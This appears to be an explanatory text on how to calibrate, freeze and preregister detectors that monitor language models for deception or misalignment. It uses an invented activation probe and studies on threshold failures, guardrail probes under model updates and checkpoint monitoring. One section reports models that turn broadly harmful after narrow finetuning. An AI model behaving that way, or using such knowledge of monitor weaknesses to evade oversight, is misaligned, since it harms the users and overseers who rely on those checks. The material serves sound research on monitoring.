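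The averaged probe caught none of the 38 unsafe cases under the 5% limit, even though its AUROC was 0.92. That AUROC is calculated over individual attempts, while the detection rate uses the highest score among a case's attempts. The primary probe's AUROC of 0.80 is calculated over cases, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.92 either. For this reason, Gao leaves the averaged probe out of his chart of AUROC against detection rates. The averaged probe raised no false alarms under either limit, so a lower threshold might have caught more unsafe cases.

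After the test, Gao recalibrated the detectors for fewer attempts per case. With the first attempt alone, the text-based detector's false-positive rate under the 10% limit was 8.8%, compared with 20% for ten attempts. Its detection rate varied from 5% to 94% depending on which single attempt he used. The ten-attempt results are therefore little help in predicting how the detectors would perform if an agent tried each task only once.

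The rates also differed between types of task. Under the 5% limit, every correct detection came from tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The text-based detector's false-positive rate was 14.3% on those tasks but 2.7% overall. A threshold calibrated on a mixture of tasks limits the false-positive rate for the whole mixture, so the rate for one type of task can still exceed the limit.

Gao had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases for this test. When he found only 38, he labelled the evidence insufficient and did not add more cases. Two extra cases could hardly have changed the conclusion about false alarms, but adding them after seeing the results would have broken his rule.

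#### Too few harmless cases

In the fourth test, the detector predicted whether a browser agent would fail at tasks in customer-management software. Its AUROC was 0.874, but there were only 23 harmless calibration cases, and a 10% limit on the false-positive rate required at least 29. No threshold qualified, so the detector never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than a false-positive rate of zero, which would have made the detector look perfect.

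None of the four tests produced an alarm that met all of his requirements. They show that a detector can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly, raise too many false alarms or lack enough data to set a threshold. They don't show how often activation detectors fail in general, because he did not choose the tasks at random and both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model.

### When the threshold also defines the target

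Whether an answer is deceptive doesn't depend on the detector's threshold. In some studies, though, the same threshold sets both when the detector raises an alarm and which cases count as dangerous. Changing it can then make the detector look better without improving any of its predictions.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, studied models that begin giving harmful answers on many topics after training on a narrow one, such as bad medical advice. They measured how far the model's activations had moved along seven directions, including ones for honesty and harmlessness, at each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at regular points during training). They used these measurements to predict the share of harmful answers each checkpoint would give to 72 test questions. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if the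 measured share exceeded a cut-off, and the monitor flagged it if the predicted share exceeded the same cut-off.

They compared cut-offs on 624 calibration checkpoints, using a score that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to catching dangerous checkpoints. A 5% cut-off scored 93.6% and a 6% cut-off scored 93.4%, but they chose 6% because it had a much lower miss rate. The counts of missed checkpoints and false alarms below are calculated from their percentages.

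| | 5% cut-off | 6% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous checkpoints | 188 | 167 |
| Missed | 30 (16.0%) | 14 (8.4%) |
| False alarms | 6 | 10 |

The miss rate fell because raising the cut-off from 5% to 6% reclassified some missed checkpoints as safe, not because the monitor caught more. The change removed 21 checkpoints from the dangerous group, those whose measured share was above 5% but not above 6%. The other 167 are dangerous at both cut-offs. If the monitor misses one of these at 5%, that checkpoint's predicted share is 5% or less, so the monitor also misses it at 6%. At most 14 of the 30 misses at 5% can therefore come from these 167 checkpoints, and at least 16 must come from the 21 that were reclassified.

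The whole improvement comes from the change of definition, because for the 167 checkpoints that are dangerous under either definition, flagging at 5% would catch at least as many as flagging at 6%. The two cut-offs also differ little in practice. With 72 usable answers, four harmful ones make 5.6% and five make 6.9%, so the choice mostly determines whether a checkpoint with four harmful answers counts as dangerous.

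Nghiem and colleagues chose the 6% cut-off for danger without using the held-out data, so they did not fit it to their main result. On 468 held-out checkpoints, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous ones and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. These figures apply to danger as defined by that cut-off. To find out which alarm level works best, researchers would have to fix the definition of danger and then vary only the alarm level.

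The calibration comparison was also easier than the intended use. Nghiem and colleagues held out one random seed at a time, so the same training topics appeared on both sides of each split. At the 6% cut-off, the monitor's balanced accuracy was 94.7% in that comparison but 71.7% when they held out whole data sets.

### When the language model changes

A threshold that tests well can also fail later if the monitor is refitted or used on different models. Nghiem and colleagues had a language model reword the prompts that define their seven directions, then refitted the monitor. Its AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but at the same threshold it missed 8.8% of dangerous checkpoints instead of 1.8%. When they applied the original monitor to models trained by a different method, it had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 but missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints.

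Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, examined what happens when a developer replaces the language model but keeps the old threshold and the old probe for flagging harmful prompts. For each pair of public models, they trained a probe on the earlier model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the later model. They repeated the threshold calculation on 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts and averaged the results.

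The largest increase in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The table shows this update and four others. Each entry in the second column is an average of ratios, so the Mistral-7B entry differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | True-positive rate | AUROC |
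|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

Most of the harmful updates raised the scores, so the probe flagged more prompts, both harmful and harmless. The last update in the table lowered them, and the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. That failure would be harder to notice in use because it produces fewer complaints about false alarms.

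Shire and Kim studied 18 cases in two groups of nine. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight cases in the first group. In the second, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The first group mostly covers updates that turn base models into instruction-following ones, while the second covers later updates and uses a different prompt format. Either the type of update or the format could therefore explain the difference. Shire and Kim chose doubling and halving as criteria after seeing the first scores, so the counts are descriptive, but the change from 1.01% to 15.12% does not depend on those criteria.

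The result also depends on which tokens the probe reads. In the second group, when the researchers read only the last position of the prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, the false-positive rate fell by more than half in three cases and doubled in none. They also re-chose the layer and regularisation for this version, so the change of tokens may not be the only cause.

#### Why AUROC missed the change

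An update can move every score by about the same amount, which barely affects the AUROC. Shire and Kim tested how much of the change in the false-positive rate this kind of movement explains. They shifted and stretched the harmless scores from before the update to match the average and spread of those after it. In 57 of the 63 cases covered by predictions they had recorded in advance, this reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. It did so in 17 of the 22 cases where the rate had changed by more than that factor. The method needs scores from after the update, so it can't forecast the change.

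Checking the AUROC after an update is therefore a poor safeguard. Across 156 combinations of update, data set and layer in the first group, a rule based on AUROC detected only 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Counting how many stored harmless prompts scored at or above the old threshold detected 94% of these cases and wrongly flagged 11% of the others.

#### Setting the threshold again

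The developer can use the same stored prompts to repair the threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 harmless prompts through each updated model and set a new threshold from the resulting scores, without changing the probe. In all nine cases in the first group, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the 1% target. This needs no new labels, because the developer already knows the prompts are harmless.

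The new threshold may not restore the true-positive rate. After the Mistral-7B update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update. Measuring the new rate requires labelled harmful prompts.

The new threshold also lacks the 95% guarantee. It sits near the tenth highest of 1,000 scores, so its false-positive rate averages about 1% but exceeds 1% nearly half the time. The stricter rule would use the fifth highest score.

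Recent unlabelled traffic is a poor substitute for stored harmless prompts. Shire and Kim tried keeping the threshold at the same position in the ranking of all incoming prompts, which worked while the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When that share rose to 5% after the update, the extra harmful prompts pushed the threshold up, and the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts on Shire and Kim's main data set.

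Shire and Kim also checked whether a leaky validation split had affected their choice of settings, and found that it had but that it doesn't explain the failures. In the second group, they had split the validation data prompt by prompt, so near-copies could fall on both sides. Keeping near-copies together changed the chosen layer or regularisation in 10 of 20 selections, but the validation AUROC never differed by more than 0.0032. In the two reported cases that were affected, the false-positive rate rose by a factor of 5.5 instead of 5.9 and by a factor of 1.05 instead of 1.17.

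### What freezing does not protect against

Freezing the threshold prevents the builders from moving it to improve their test results, but it doesn't keep the false-positive rate constant. The rate can change when the detector is run on different harmless texts, when someone updates the language model, or when each case contains more answers than the calibration cases did. Even with a well-calibrated threshold, the detector can still catch too few lies to be useful.

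The builders should therefore record the threshold, the exact model version and what counts as one case. They should also keep the 300 honest answers so they can run them through an updated model and count the alarms. If they then move the threshold, they have a new configuration and must measure its true-positive rate in a new test, because the AUROC of 0.81 and the alarm rates from the original test describe the old model.

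## Writing the frozen configuration and running the test once

Once the builders of the invented detector have a setting and a threshold, they write every choice into one file before scoring any test answer. The file is detailed enough that another team with the same data would get the same result. It also states how they will judge that result, because otherwise they could decide what counts as success after seeing it.

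### The configuration file

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0, frozen 12 October 2026 |
| Language model | 32-layer model, weights revision 7c41e0, 16-bit precision |
| Prompts | System prompt and chat template, file hash 58d2… |
| Data | File hashes 3e1f… (training), 90ac… (validation), d47b… (calibration), 1b66… (test); no prompt in two files; one answer per prompt in calibration and test |
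| Labels | Labelling guide, version 2 |
| Layer | Output of layer 16 of 32, counting from 1 |
| Rank | 4 principal components, fitted on the training answers |
| Signature | Average over the answer's tokens, without the prompt or the end marker |
| Preprocessing | After averaging, subtract the training mean and divide by the training standard deviation, then apply the PCA |
| Probe | Logistic regression, regularisation strength 1, weights file hash a90e… |
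| Random seeds | 7 for dividing the data, 11 for the bootstrap |
| Threshold | 1.874, the ninth highest of 300 calibration scores |
| Comparison rule | Alarm if the score is strictly above the threshold |
| Primary metric | AUROC on the test set, reported with the true- and false-positive rates at the threshold |
| Success criterion | The 95% bootstrap interval for the AUROC lies entirely above 0.75 |
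| Exclusions | Empty answers and answers that hit the token limit |
| Minimum sample | 180 honest and 180 deceptive answers after exclusions |
| Secondary results | AUROC of the last token at layer 16 and rank 4; AUROC of a classifier that sees only the text |
| Sensitivity sweep | The other 47 settings, run after the primary result, all reported |

Some of these entries prevent mistakes that are easy to make. A developer can replace a public model's files without renaming the model, so the builders record the revision of the weights. "Layer 16" is ambiguous because code that counts from zero gives the 16th layer the number 15. The comparison rule specifies what happens when a score equals the threshold, a detail that Gao had to correct after his test.

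The builders save the trained probe as well as the recipe for training it. *External validation of machine learning models* recommends that researchers publish a model's weights and its data-processing steps before testing it on independent data, so that nobody can adjust the model in between.

A detector with a true AUROC of 0.75 would meet the success criterion only about 2.5% of the time, while one with a true AUROC of 0.81 would meet it about three times in four. The criterion covers only the AUROC, so builders who need a useful alarm could also require a minimum true-positive rate, as Gao did.

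The exclusions must not depend on the detector's scores, or the builders could drop the answers it gets wrong. The builders apply the exclusions and count the remaining answers before scoring any, to check whether they have enough.

Finally, they run the complete test script on the validation answers as a rehearsal. It should return the AUROC they already know, 0.841, and any other figure means the script or the configuration contains a mistake. Then they freeze the configuration file and run the script on the test answers. The AUROC is 0.81, with an interval from 0.77 to 0.85, so the detector meets the criterion. It flags 7 of the 200 honest answers and 54 of the 200 deceptive ones.

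### What hashes and timestamps establish

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. The most common kind, SHA-256, has 64 characters however large the file is, and a tiny edit to the file produces a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If the builders publish the hash of their configuration, readers can later check that the file they receive is the one the builders hashed.

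However, a hash does not show when it was computed. Someone who edits the configuration after the test can compute a new hash, so the builders need an outside record of when the original existed. Registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted timestamp each plan and let its author keep it private for a while. Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, is weaker evidence because its dates normally come from the author's own computer.

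Some studies acknowledge this weakness. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the hash of its plan and the time of its freeze to the second, but notes that the time is recorded only in a private repository. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) likewise describes its timestamps and hashes as local records. Readers of either study can check a copy of the plan but have to trust the date.

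Even a hash with an independent timestamp cannot show that nobody had seen the test data. A team could run the test, write a configuration that fits the result and register it the next day as a plan. It could also register 48 configurations privately and reveal only the one that did best.

The best protection is to create the test data after the freeze. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) committed a file with its hypotheses, thresholds, sample sizes and exclusion rules before generating the data for each stage. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) instead included the held-out data files in its freezes. This prevents anyone from swapping the cases later, but readers have to trust that nobody measured them before the freeze. If a data set already exists, an outside party can hold the test labels until the configuration is public.

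### Freezing edits to a language model

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies a fault in Google's Gemma 4 models. When asked for a long list, such as all 88 constellations, the models sometimes repeat one entry until they run out of space. To find small weight changes that would stop this, the researchers compared candidate edits on eight prompts, each run with eight random seeds and with reasoning mode on and off, which gave 128 outputs per model.

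The researchers chose one edit for each of four models and froze those edits. The held-out test used new seeds and six other prompts, four of them reworded from earlier ones. Before inspecting any outputs, they hash-locked the inputs, the scripts and the file paths of the edited models. If they hashed only the paths, someone could still have replaced the models stored there, so hashing the weights too is safer.

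| Edit | Loops on selection data (of 128) | Loops on held-out data (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| E2B model, two neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B model, three neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B model, three expert modules | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B model, 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

The four edits removed 88% of the loops on the selection data and 74% on the held-out data, where the total fell from 46 to 12. An edit to a single neuron in the E2B model lost far more of its effect. It removed all 13 loops on the selection data but only reduced them from 6 to 4 on the held-out data, where it stopped five loops and caused three new ones. Editing one neuron would have seemed sufficient from the selection data alone.

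All the loops in the held-out test came from the four reworded prompts. Neither the original nor the edited models looped on the two new prompts, so the test supports a claim about rewordings of known problem prompts but provides little evidence about other tasks.

### A plan archived before the test existed

Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, trained sixty small systems that the paper calls societies. Each has four modules that share one language model and pass lists of numbers to each other. Marincat tested whether a society gets better at new combinations of familiar arithmetic operations if each module can read only its own part of the problem.

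Marincat hashed 38 files containing the code, thresholds and decision rules, and deposited them in a public repository. Software Heritage, an independent archive of source code, stored a copy on 11 September 2026. Marincat drew the random seed that determined the arithmetic tasks only after that, so nobody could have fitted the rules to those tasks.

The test required the restricted society's accuracy to be at least 0.20 higher in at least 11 of 12 matched pairs, both on combinations of two operations and on combinations of three. It also set conditions on typical and minimum accuracy. All 12 pairs passed, with median advantages of 0.846 and 0.859. The script that computed the verdict ran once and created a lock file to block a second run.

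Marincat also discloses several departures from the plan.

- A program that compiled the results stopped because it expected 1,224 cases per society in one diagnostic and found 2,448. The expected figure assumed two sets of phrasings instead of the four in the frozen specification. Marincat corrected the two fields that contained the figure, archived the old version and started the verdict script 33 seconds after depositing the correction.
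- The plan was to evaluate no society until all sixty had finished training. The software instead evaluated each one as it finished, so 59 of the 60 evaluations came too early, and Marincat saw results before making the correction.
- Marincat did not keep the records of some checks on the rented computers or the duplicate outputs of some later analyses.

The correction is easy to accept even though Marincat had seen results, because the frozen specification implies 2,448 whatever the outcome and the wrong figure was not used in scoring. Breaking the embargo is more serious, because someone who sees early results can stop or repeat a run that looks bad. Marincat reports no such decisions and says that only logged equipment failures led to reruns. Readers depend on Marincat's account for this, although the smallest advantage in any pair was 0.39, well above the required 0.20.

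### A probe that failed its sealed test

Hashes matter most when a result is disappointing. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports a preregistered probe that did no better than guessing, first on validation data and then on a sealed test.

The study used text puzzles in which a language model chooses between two moves, A and B. Each move leads along a branch of named states towards a reward. Sion asked whether the activations just before the answer reveal the second state on the branch the model is about to reject. A probe had to pick that state from six candidates, and it succeeded only if it was right on both puzzles in a related pair. Guessing would succeed on 1/36 of the pairs (0.028).

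The probe scored each candidate c as

s(c) = zᵀ U Vᵀ e(c),

where z is the activation and e(c) is the list of numbers the model uses to represent the candidate's name. The matrices U and V reduce each of these to r numbers, where r is the rank, and the score is the sum of their products.

#### Choosing the setting

Sion's search covered 17 of the 62 activation vectors stored for each puzzle, two ranks (8 and 32) and four regularisation strengths, which makes 136 settings. Each setting was fitted with three random seeds, for 408 fits in total. The written rule was to choose the setting with the highest average over the seeds on 77 validation pairs. Ties went to the lower rank, then the stronger regularisation, then the earlier vector. The protocol also prohibited choosing from an incomplete search.

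The vector at index 32 with rank 8 had the highest validation accuracy, at 0.030. That is about 7 successes in 231 attempts, where guessing would give 6.4, or 0.028. The best of 136 scores should benefit from some luck, so a result this close to chance is no sign of a signal. A simple baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice of A or B, but no activations, reached 0.156 on the same pairs.

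#### Why the layer stayed the same

Sion kept the selected setting because the protocol required testing whichever setting was chosen on the validation data, even if it seemed likely to fail. The test was meant to measure how well the planned probe worked, and the reasons for any failure were left for later.

Sion could have withdrawn the protocol, designed a better probe on the development data and frozen a new version without biasing the test, because nobody had seen the test results. But choosing another layer from the same search would have made no sense, because the rule had already selected the best one. Searching over more layers or changing the score would have made the work a different study, and the failure of the original plan might have gone unreported.

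#### The result

Sion froze the protocol and 16 trained predictors, including the probe and its baselines, and then ran the language model on 4,800 new puzzles. The plan required at least 180 usable pairs from at least 100 families of related puzzles, and the run yielded 293 from 200 families.

| Detector | Accuracy on test pairs | Probe minus baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.020 | |
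| Average of the prompt's word representations | 0.000 | +0.020 (0.007 to 0.038) |
| Probe trained on shuffled targets | 0.020 | 0.000 (−0.021 to 0.020) |
| Text features and observed choice | 0.195 | −0.174 (−0.220 to −0.129) |
| Other states, then elimination | 0.020 | +0.001 (−0.016 to 0.020) |

To succeed, the probe had to beat all four baselines, with every interval above zero, but it beat only one. It was right on about 6 of the 293 pairs, while the text-and-choice baseline was right on about 57, or 0.195. Comparing the probe with that baseline is more informative than comparing it with chance, because a probe could do somewhat better than chance and still do worse than predicting from the puzzle's text.

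#### The follow-up experiments

Sion then investigated why the probe had failed, using only development data, and labelled every result exploratory. The probe could not identify even states that were printed in the prompt. It represented each candidate by its name alone, without the context in which it appeared. The failed test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the model represents the rejected branch. A trial on an easier target before the freeze would have exposed the problem while the test set was still unused.

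A version of the probe that read the candidates in context reached 0.688 on the development pairs. But a control that identified the chosen state and picked the other one reached 0.818, so the new probe could have reached its score without any information about the rejected branch. Sion had already written and hashed a protocol for a second test, but suspended it before generating any test puzzles.

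In a third experiment, Sion redesigned the puzzles to block this shortcut and required the probe to pass checks on easier targets first. The probe passed them, but chose correctly between two possible continuations of the rejected branch in 52.1% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing (p = 0.18). A new test with 600 families would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect that small, so Sion did not run one.

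### What may change after the freeze

Unexpected problems can arise after a plan is frozen, and a ban on all changes would force researchers to publish known errors. An amendment is safest when it is made before the data are collected. The original plan for Sion's third experiment assumed that a probe without information would get both puzzles in a pair right 25% of the time. In a simulation, a probe that always gave opposite answers to the two puzzles got both right half the time and passed the planned test in every simulated study. Sion replaced the test before recording any activations for that experiment.

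*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) includes an amendment written while a test was running. The researchers had found a flaw in their measurements on other data. Before reading any answers or scores from the new test, they added a corrected method and new scoring, but kept the original method with all its original metrics. Readers can therefore compare the two methods and see how much the amendment matters. The researchers disclose that they had already seen the jobs' progress and statistics on how the data were built.

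The builders of the invented detector put the following rules in their configuration.

| Problem | What they do | What they disclose | New test data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run crashes before producing scores | Fix the cause and rerun the same configuration | The crash and the fix | No |
| Too few cases, found before scoring | Collect more by the same procedure | Both counts | No, the new cases join the test set |
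| Too few cases, found after scoring | Report insufficient evidence | The count and the scores | Yes |
| The code departs from the configuration | Correct the code and rerun | Both results and how they found the bug | No |
| The configuration contains a mistake | Report the frozen result, then a corrected one as exploratory | Both results | Yes, to confirm the corrected version |
| The detector fails the criterion | Report the failure | The full result | Yes, for any new version |
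| Someone saw test scores before the freeze | Treat the test set as validation data | Who saw what, and when | Yes |

Sion's first attempt to record the test activations crashed because of a wrong file path, before the language model had processed any puzzles. Rerunning it could not bias the test, because there were no results to react to. A crash halfway through is riskier if partial scores are visible, so the builders' script displays nothing until it has scored every answer.

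Bugs are harder to handle because people search for them more thoroughly when a result disappoints. If the builders had got 0.74, they might have checked every line of code and found an error whose correction raised the score to 0.78. If they had got 0.81, they could have missed an equally large error in their favour. So before the test they write down which checks they will make afterwards, and they make them whatever the result. Reporting the result before and after each correction shows readers whether the correction raised or lowered it.

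A mistake in the configuration is harder to correct after the test than a bug in the code. If the configuration specifies layer 16 but the code reads layer 17, the correction is obvious. If the configuration itself specifies layer 17 because of a typing error, the builders can cite the selection rule as evidence of what they meant, but they are still asking readers to accept a change made after the result. Such errors are best caught in the dry run on validation data.

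The same dry run needs to cover the secondary analyses. One of Sion's could not run because the frozen predictors were built for six candidates and some puzzles had seven or ten.

A result just below the required threshold still counts as a failure. In the study that preceded the sixty societies, median accuracy was 0.6988 and the requirement was 0.70. Marincat reports that study as a formal miss, and ran the new one with new tasks and newly trained systems instead of lowering the threshold or combining the two sets of results.

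### Using one test set many times

When a detector's builders or other teams use results on a test set to guide changes to the detector, later scores on that test set tend to be too high.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a held-out set can inflate accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples with 10,000 random features and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept features whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The resulting classifier scored more than 63% on the held-out set because it combined the slight accidental advantages of 500 features.

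Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the researcher and the held-out data. For each question, it works as follows.

1. It computes the classifier's accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a tolerance with some random noise added, it returns the training figure.
3. Otherwise it returns the held-out figure, also with noise, and deducts one from a budget.
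4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The researcher learns little about the held-out data as long as the classifier doesn't overfit, and the noise hides the influence of individual examples. In the same experiment, this prevented the classifier from overfitting to the held-out set. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of that set, but only if the number that reveal overfitting grows no faster than roughly the square of the set's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this restriction as the main limit of the method.

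According to the formula in the proof, the guarantee also requires about five million test answers to measure the accuracy of 48 settings to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their experiment than the proof requires, so the method may work with far fewer answers, but without the guarantee.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler method for competitions in which teams submit many entries and see their scores. The method publishes a new score only if the entry beats the team's previous best by a fixed margin. Suppose a team's lowest error rate is 26% and the margin is 2 percentage points. If the team submits an entry with an error rate of 25%, it still sees 26%. An entry with an error rate of 22% gets a new score. Teams therefore can't use small accidental improvements as a guide.

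The Ladder's worst-case error grows very slowly with the number of entries k, in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3) for n test cases. But for 48 entries and 400 answers, the bound still exceeds 40 percentage points, whatever the margin. Neither method can make up for a small test set, and for most detector studies, collecting new answers is easier.

#### Large benchmarks held up well

In practice, heavy reuse of a test set has often done less damage than these worst cases suggest. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. Accuracy fell on the new images, but each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If overfitting to the old test sets had caused the drop, later models should have lost more,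 because their designers had had more time to adapt to those sets. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes the effect of adaptation in that study as limited to non-existent, and reports the same for a new test set of handwritten digits. This may be because the models make similar mistakes, as the title suggests, so their scores share much of the same chance error, as those of neighbouring layers do. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in the submissions to a real competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests.

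The size of the test set also matters. With an accuracy of 75%, the best of 1,000 equally good and independent models would score about 0.6 percentage points too high on 50,000 test images, and about 7 points too high on 400 answers. ImageNet's good record is therefore weak reassurance for someone who repeatedly tests on a small set of deceptive answers.

### Whether to preregister predictive models

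Preregistration means publishing or depositing a plan before carrying it out. It is common in psychology and medicine but rare in machine learning, where many researchers think a held-out test set is enough protection. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) argue that a test set is not enough, because researchers can still choose a prediction problem that gives the result they want. In their example, predicting whether a social media post will get at least ten shares can be close to 100% accurate, because few posts get that many. Predicting the number of shares with the same data and model explains only about 35% of the variation.

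They propose a two-part form. Researchers complete the first part before training, stating the question, outcome, features, data split, metrics and baselines. They complete the second part after validation but before the test, recording the final model with its settings and seeds, any earlier access to the test data, planned secondary analyses and changes to the first part. For the invented detector, the selection rule covers some of the first part, and the frozen configuration covers the second.

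To try out preregistration, researchers gave six doctoral students 90 minutes each to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. Several needed reminders to commit to particular metrics or ways of handling missing data. Afterwards, the researchers asked what they would do if the test result were lower than expected. Although the researchers had explained the goals of preregistration at the start of the session, three students described steps, such as retuning the model and testing again, that would make the reported result unreliable unless disclosed.

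All but one of the students saw benefits in the form. The study shows that the temptation exists, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether preregistration reduces that temptation.

The students also objected that filling in the forms takes time and that it can be hard to know the best metric before working with the data. They added that a researcher may already know a public data set from earlier work, and that some research is exploratory and has no hypothesis to register. One student worried that rivals would copy registered ideas, but registries let authors keep a plan private until they publish.

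The most serious objection is that a dishonest or careless researcher can register one plan and follow another. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the proposal she co-authored, Jessica Hullman concedes that "it's still an honor system". She warns against treating registration as a stamp of quality. A team can register a poor metric or an unrepresentative test set, and careful researchers may be the most likely to register. One student suggested automatically logging each step of data preparation and model training, which would make departures from a plan easier to detect.

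Hofman and colleagues expect preregistration to help most where new data are hard to get, because nobody is likely to discover later that a result was inflated. A company that sees fresh cases every day will soon notice an overfitted model, and a benchmark with a fixed metric leaves researchers fewer choices. Studies of deception detectors usually have a few hundred labelled answers, many possible definitions of the target and no steady supply of new cases, so they are among those with the most to gain. Builders who already keep a configuration file have little extra work to do, because they only need to deposit it with a registry before the test.

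## What a sensitivity sweep can and cannot show

After recording the primary result of 0.81, the invented detector's builders run the other 47 settings on the same 400 test answers. This shows how much the result depends on the layer, rank and signature they froze. If the score drops sharply when the probe moves by one layer, the primary result supports a narrower claim than if the score barely changes. But the sweep also produces 47 new scores, some above 0.81, and the builders need to know how they may use them.

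### Three kinds of sensitivity analysis

Researchers use the term "sensitivity analysis" for several different things, none of them related to the true-positive rate, which medical researchers also call sensitivity.

| What changes | Data | What it can show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The setting | Validation | How clearly the data favoured the chosen setting | Rerun the selection rule on resampled prompts |
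| The setting | Test | How far the result depends on the setting | Score the other 47 settings |
| The question | Usually test | Whether a related claim also holds | Count half-truths as deceptive, or score whole conversations |

Once the settings are frozen, an analysis on validation data can no longer change them and can only show how close the choice was.

A change to the evaluation task is easy to mistake for a change to the detector. Suppose the builders relabel 30 evasive test answers from honest to deceptive and the AUROC rises to 0.84. The detector is the same, but its task is now different and apparently easier. Changing the unit of evaluation also changes the task, which is why Gao could not compare his averaged probe's AUROC over single attempts with his primary probe's AUROC over whole cases.

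Drug regulators draw this distinction formally. Under ICH E9(R1), a 2019 guideline from an international council of regulators and drug companies, trial designers should define an estimand, the exact quantity the trial will estimate. The definition covers the treatment, the patients, the outcome, the summary measure and the handling of events such as a patient switching drugs. A sensitivity analysis estimates the same quantity under different assumptions, for example about patients whose final measurements are missing. Other analyses beyond the main one are supplementary and generally carry less weight. The guideline also favours changing assumptions in a structured way, because if several change at once, it is hard to tell which one made the difference.

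Under this definition, whether the 47 other scores count as a sensitivity analysis depends on the claim. If the claim is about the frozen detector, they are supplementary, because a probe at another layer is a different detector. A sensitivity analysis of the 0.81 would keep the detector fixed and vary something else, such as the rule for excluding answers or the method of calculating the interval. If the claim is that probes of this type can detect deception in this language model, the choice of layer is one of its assumptions, and the sweep tests it. The builders' main claim is about the frozen detector.

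### The results for the invented detector

This table gives the test AUROCs for the whole-answer average. The frozen setting is layer 16 at rank 4.

| Layer | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.69 | **0.81** | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 24 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 28 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
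| 32 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The best last-token setting scored 0.79. Across both signatures, the 24 settings at layer 12 or later with rank 4 or 16 scored from 0.70 to 0.86, and the other 24 scored from 0.52 to 0.70.

The result depends on some choices of rank and layer. No setting at rank 1, or at layer 4 or 8, scored above 0.70. Other choices matter much less. Among the 12 whole-answer settings at layer 12 or later with rank 4 or 16, the lowest score is 0.77 and the frozen setting is near the middle. The builders would have got a similar result if they had frozen layer 12 or 24.

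### Why the highest score stays secondary

Layer 20 at rank 16 scored 0.86, but it was chosen from 48 candidates using the test answers. As with the validation scores, luck could account for about 0.03 of its 0.05 lead over the frozen setting, and the remaining 0.02 may be a real improvement.

The validation data give some idea of how much of layer 20's lead on the test data is real. On the validation answers, layer 20 at rank 16 scored 0.834 and the frozen setting scored 0.841. Averaged over the two data sets, layer 20 leads by about 0.02. Even that comparison is imperfect, because each data set favours the setting that was picked for scoring well on it. The builders chose the frozen setting on the validation data, and layer 20 stood out because it came top of the sweep on the test data.

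The usual confidence intervals don't account for the number of settings either. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, so among 48 intervals, 2.4 will miss on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 91%.

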